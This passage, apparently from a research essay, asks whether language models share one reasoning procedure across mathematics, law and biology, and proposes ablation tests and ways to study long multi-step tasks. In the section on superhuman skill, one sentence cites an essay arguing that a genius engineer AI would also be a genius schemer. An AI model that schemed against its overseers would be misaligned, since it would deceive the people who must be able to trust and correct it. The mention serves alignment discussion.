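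A better test would borrow the method neuroscientists use to find the brain's multiple-demand network. Researchers could give a model the same passage with two questions, one that requires working something out and one whose answer the passage states directly. They would repeat this in mathematics, law and biology, and look for units that are more active on the harder question in all three. The case for a single procedure would be much stronger if disabling those units ruined the harder answers in all three subjects, and in a fourth not used in the search, but left the easy answers intact.

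### Whether a superhuman skill would spread

Suppose training on mathematics makes a model better than any human mathematician. If the model reasons with a single procedure in every subject, it should also become a much better lawyer and biologist, limited mainly by its knowledge of law and biology. The ability would also be hard to confine to safe uses. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* draws this conclusion, arguing that a genius engineer would necessarily also be a genius schemer.

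If subjects share a toolkit, transfer between them depends on which parts improved. A model that became better at keeping many intermediate results in a common format might also become better at following a long contract. A model that mainly learned faster calculation and more theorems probably wouldn't. The improved part would also have to be what was limiting performance in the other subject, as in the earlier two-stage example. Some skills could therefore become superhuman together while others didn't improve.

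A general factor alone is no reason to expect gains in one subject to spread to others. If mathematics and law scores have risen together because developers trained each new model on more of everything, training on mathematics alone could raise mathematics scores without raising law scores.

Superhuman chess programs never became good at law, but this is weak evidence against a general reasoning core. Their developers built them only to play chess, so they had no circuits for law that getting better at chess could have improved.

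### Larger models and longer tasks

Most of the circuit studies used open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and larger models may not work the same way. Overlap doesn't seem to change consistently with model size. The most important heads for names and colors overlapped less in larger versions of GPT-2, while features for different languages overlapped more in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model. The J-space experiments used frontier models, but they tested a shared format more thoroughly than a shared procedure.

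The length of the tasks may matter even more. Circuit studies usually examine how a model produces one token or a very short answer. A model that works on a problem for hours writes down intermediate results, checks them and changes its approach. The general part of its reasoning could be how it chooses each next step, spread over thousands of tokens, while different neurons carry out the steps. A search for shared neurons at the last token of an arithmetic problem would miss this.

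The hybrid models improved when vectors prompted them to take steps such as checking a result. This suggests that a general reasoning core may control the order of steps, but the evidence covers only mathematics. To test the idea more widely, researchers could find the parts of a reasoning model that trigger checking and changes of approach in long proofs, then disable them while the model writes a proof, works through a legal dispute, and plans a biology experiment. If the model could still carry out individual steps but failed to organize them in all three subjects, control over the order of steps would be the most general part of its reasoning.
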